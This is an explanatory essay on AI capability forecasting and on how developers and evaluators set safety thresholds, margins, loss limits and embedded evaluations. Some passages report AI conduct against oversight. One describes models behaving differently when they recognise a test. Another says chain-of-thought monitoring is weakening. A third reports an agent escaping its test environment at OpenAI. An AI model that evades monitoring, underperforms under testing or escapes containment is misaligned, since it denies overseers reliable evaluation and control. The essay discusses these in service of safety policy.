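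In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder here means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The forecast relied on METR's time horizons. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how fast horizons would grow. Better measurements of the trend would resolve only part of this uncertainty. The group added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on companies' revenue, and its dates moved slightly earlier.

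A larger revision followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

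Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

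The group's estimate is the second half of 2027 when it extends the recent trend in models' research judgment, and mid-2028 when it extends researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. When it kept only the runs of its earlier model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median was February 2027. Several of these calculations depend on the same recent acceleration, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

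The acceleration is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fitted a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, a forecaster who extends the average rate since late 2025 would be counting the jump as part of the ongoing trend.

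This revision concerns only the pace of general progress, and no one can check the new dates yet. The earlier model's error is still a reason to be cautious about extrapolation, since progress may change speed because of what the models can already do. Even if forecasters correctly predicted the date of a superhuman researcher, they would not know which other skills models will acquire before then, or in what order.

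### Skills that nobody asked about

Scores like these cannot measure how often forecasters overlook a skill, because forecasters are scored only on the skills they were asked about. Most questions in forecasting surveys are about existing benchmarks, since those give a clear result. The questions therefore tend to cover skills that researchers have already identified and that developers can train for.

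This kind of forecasting seems to have missed several of the skills described earlier. People noticed GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots after its release, and amateurs started solving historical ciphers in the same month. Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's loss curve points to the same gap. To measure forecasting better, researchers could list the most important new skills after each major release, look for dated forecasts of each one, and count those with no forecast as misses.

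Existing forecasting questions can be coarse, as in the case of hacking. Forecasters were asked about Cybench, whose challenges have prepared solutions. ExploitGym and ExploitBench use flaws in real software, but their results came out only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

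## How developers and evaluators handle thresholds they cannot predict

Forecasters often fail to predict when models will gain individual skills, so AI developers rely on policies that commit them to testing for dangerous ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. The developer also sets out how and when it will test for these capabilities, and how the results will affect its decisions about building and releasing models.

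Tests take time to run and safeguards take time to build, so a developer cannot wait until a model crosses a policy threshold to start preparing. It has to guess which skills to test for and how far the next model will advance. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

Testing just before release may also be too late. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used Claude Mythos Preview widely for its own research and programming before any customer had access. A model that could tamper with its developer's systems would be dangerous from the first day of internal use.

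### How tests miss a new skill

Sometimes nobody has written a test for the skill. A policy that lists dangerous capabilities doesn't protect against one missing from the list. GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots was harmless enough, but people noticed it only after the release. Pachocki expects more surprises as pretraining loss falls further, and wrote of the coming capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today". Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in the forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

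In other cases a test exists but has become too easy. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU exam in 2020, while GPT-4 later scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety policies because developers use tests mainly to rule out danger. If a model fails questions that are easier than the dangerous task, it probably can't do the task, but answering them all doesn't show whether it can. METR used a nearly saturated test to estimate Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a policy threshold at 40 hours could not have told from this estimate whether the model was far below the threshold or well past it.

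In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update's longer and more open-ended tasks are also harder to score. Newsroom America reports that one task asked models to design evaluations, which METR's researchers had to judge, and another asked models to rate philosophical arguments. A program can't check either kind of answer the way it checks computer code.

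For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes a more realistic test than a set of questions. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Recruiting and supervising the novices takes time, so the developer may have a newer model by the time the results arrive.

A low score can also come from weak elicitation. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release, with ten business days of access. Users have months, and can build better tools around the model. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task on 0.5% of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 5% chance of seeing a success, while users who make 1,000 attempts between them have a 99% chance. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents, and few evaluators could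 pay for a test on that scale.

Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently during a test could score below its real ability, and giving it more attempts would not correct the error.

Finally, the developer may keep training a model after the test. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint did better than an earlier one on both simulated attacks, although the numbers were small. Anyone who tested only the earlier checkpoint would probably have underestimated the later one. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time to act on the result before release.

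### How large a safety margin must be

A developer can allow for progress between tests by acting before a model reaches the policy threshold. If a capability doubles every d months and the next test is g months away, it can grow in the meantime by a factor of

growth = 2^(g/d)

If time horizons double every 3.5 months, about the recent pace, and tests are six months apart, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.5), or about 3.3, between tests.

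| Doubling time | 3 months between tests | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. To allow for 3.3-fold growth in the six months between tests, the developer should act once a model's horizon reaches about 12 hours. On METR's curve, a model at that level would complete roughly 26% of 40-hour tasks. If the safeguards take another three months to build, the developer has to allow for nine months of progress and start building them when the horizon is just under seven hours.

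Measurement error makes the margin much larger. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. To allow for an error of that size as well as six months of progress, the developer would need a margin of 3.3 × 5.5, or 18, and would have to act at an estimated 2.2 hours, a level Opus 4.5 had already passed in 2025. In this example, removing the measurement error would help more than testing more often. Without the error, the developer could wait until the estimate reached 12 hours, whereas testing every three months instead of six would let it wait only until about four hours.

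The formula's assumption of steady growth is risky. Suppose a developer makes eight months of progress in two, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 4.9, but the formula would have allowed for a factor of only 1.5. A developer can reduce this risk by scheduling tests by progress as well as by date, for example by also testing each time a capability index rises by a set amount.

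For a skill with a steep threshold, a margin on the skill's own score is almost useless. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded in exploiting the Firefox flaws, and the next model in the comparison succeeded 72% of the time. A trigger between those scores would not help, because the developer never sees a model that scores in that range. The margin has to apply to a measure that rises earlier, such as general capability or success at the preliminary stages of an attack, which ExploitBench records.

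### Adding safeguards without proof that a model needs them

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included programs that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models had crossed the threshold at which its policy requires these safeguards. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it turned the safeguards on without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

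OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level in its policy that triggers extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies began adding safeguards when they could not show a model to be safe, instead of waiting for evidence of danger, which may come only after release. This approach needs a much less precise forecast, but some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, and filters will sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists.

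This approach suits biology better than hacking. Virology scores have risen slowly, so models may stay for a long time in the range where danger is possible but unproven, giving developers time to improve their safeguards. Models' ability to write exploits passed through the same range within about one release.

People can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when they have good access to the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of how far AI was automating its own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

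*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's assessment. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A policy with a fixed threshold can make the difference between 1.97 and 2 look decisive, even though it is meaningless with this much uncertainty.

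### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had clearer evidence about Mythos Preview because the model had already written working exploits. Its main decision was who should have access. It withheld the model from the general public and gave access to selected companies, which could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

The restriction reduced misuse by customers but did little about risks inside Anthropic, where the model had access to the company's systems. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic judged the overall risk of harmful autonomous actions to be very low, but higher than for previous models. Part of the argument was that earlier models had shown no sign of consistently pursuing harmful goals, so a similar model probably would not either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the gap in capability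 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. A model released after such a jump is harder to assess because it can do more and because experience with older models is a poorer guide to its behaviour.

Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard would be insufficient for more capable models.

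Withholding a model costs its developer sales, delays the benefits to everyone else, and works only until someone else releases a comparable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, reached a level of hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's about half a year later. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview had those months to repair their software, but one developer's restriction could not have given them several years.

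### Limits based on pretraining loss

All of these measures require someone to identify a dangerous skill. Much of the appeal of a limit on pretraining loss is that developers could agree to stop at a certain loss even if they did not know which capabilities further training would produce.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent. OpenAI depends heavily on this method, and Pachocki reports that it is becoming less reliable. One reason is that better pretrained models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lower pretraining loss therefore weakens the monitoring directly, whatever skills come with it, which is a reason to base the limit on loss.

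OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman followed on 30 November with a broader proposal that companies show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued for shared rules on the grounds that a cautious company otherwise falls behind, and gave OpenAI as an example. In September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

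Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss because loss does not depend on RL, and so misses much of what makes models capable, and because developers could game it. Lorica summarises two further objections from Kaplan's post: a limit would push companies to do more RL, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

OpenAI's o3 is already good evidence for the first objection, because it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index with almost the same loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. If the growth of time horizons slowed in proportion, they would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months instead of 3.3. Evaluators would have more time,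 but models could still cross thresholds.

Gaming would be hard to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would be easy to catch, but they expect subtler tricks. They suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or to train for something other than predicting the next token.

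Companies also differ in how they split text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. In an invented example, one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 1.00 per token, while another splits it into 1,300 with a loss of 0.77. Both have a total loss of about 1,000, so they predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.80 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy. The companies would still have to agree on which text to use for the measurement.

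Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in larger models. If the limit were then lifted, or one company ignored it, a single training run could apply all those methods at once. Something similar may explain the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, if the company was catching up after a delay. A limit could therefore make later thresholds more abrupt, unless it were lifted in small steps with tests at each one. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a limit that also covers new training methods, but they think even the simpler limit would be good.

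Limits based on training compute or loss have weaknesses too. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reprints, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus calls loss a much better basis for a limit than training compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would not account for. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers compute limits or mandatory delays before deployment, because a company could easily raise its loss while barely affecting the abilities it cares about.

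### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually had little time and have depended on what the developer told them. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's test of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text.

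Early in 2026, METR had tried a broader approach, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which METR reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under this arrangement, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluating Anthropic's systems. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

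METR's assessment of Anthropic in November is the best example so far of what such access can provide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores and data on training compute, staffing and AI use. The assessment took about half a year of one person's work, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size but a lot for a non-profit that has to cover several companies.

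The access let METR test whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration at Anthropic, which outsiders could only guess at. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident it did not. METR's main estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the main estimate to 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

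Readers cannot judge most of this because Anthropic redacted material, which it said was to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed which important topics it could and could not discuss. Lorica also notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This would suit capability thresholds well, because if a claim such as "this model cannot write a working browser exploit in 1,000 attempts" is false, an evaluator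 can demonstrate it.

So far, developers have mostly taken these steps voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Pachocki likewise wants governments or outside auditors to turn companies' policies into compulsory standards. Binding rules would spread the burden of caution across competitors, but lawmakers would find it as hard as developers do to name dangerous skills in advance.

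### Matching the response to the source of a skill

If a dangerous skill comes from targeted training, the developer can decide not to do that training. Pachocki gives a harmless example. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research with additional focus, but it has prioritized automating AI research. The company could choose how much extra effort to put into mathematics, but general progress and earlier training still made its models good enough to go on to solve open problems.

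Filtering biology out of pretraining data effectively limited small models' knowledge of specialised facts, but K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement in hacking without the dedicated security training. Leaving out specialised material is therefore a reasonable defence when a skill depends on rare facts that users can't supply themselves. When a skill consists mostly of general abilities, leaving out this material at best delays its development.

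A developer that trains a model for a sensitive skill can say so before the training starts. When OpenAI announced the finished GPT-5.3-Codex, it disclosed that it had trained the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Earlier notice, even if only to evaluators, would let them prepare harder tests, measure the skill at successive checkpoints, and later tell how much the training had contributed.

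No one can declare in advance a skill that emerges as a by-product of general progress, so evaluators have to search for such skills. They can run short tests of many different skills on every major checkpoint, including skills that no one has tried to improve. For skills that would be dangerous, they can track the component at which the model is weakest. Playground's comparison of robot control with coding ability suggests also looking closely at any model that does much better at one skill than its general scores predict, whether or not its developer intended the improvement.

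Developers will usually have to decide while still unsure whether a capability comes from general scaling or targeted training. They can start their search with the list of RL tasks, because transfer seems strongest between closely related skills. A developer that trains models to repair security flaws should test whether the models can also exploit such flaws, before the training is finished. Embedded evaluators could also check the list, which outsiders have never been able to do for Mythos Preview.
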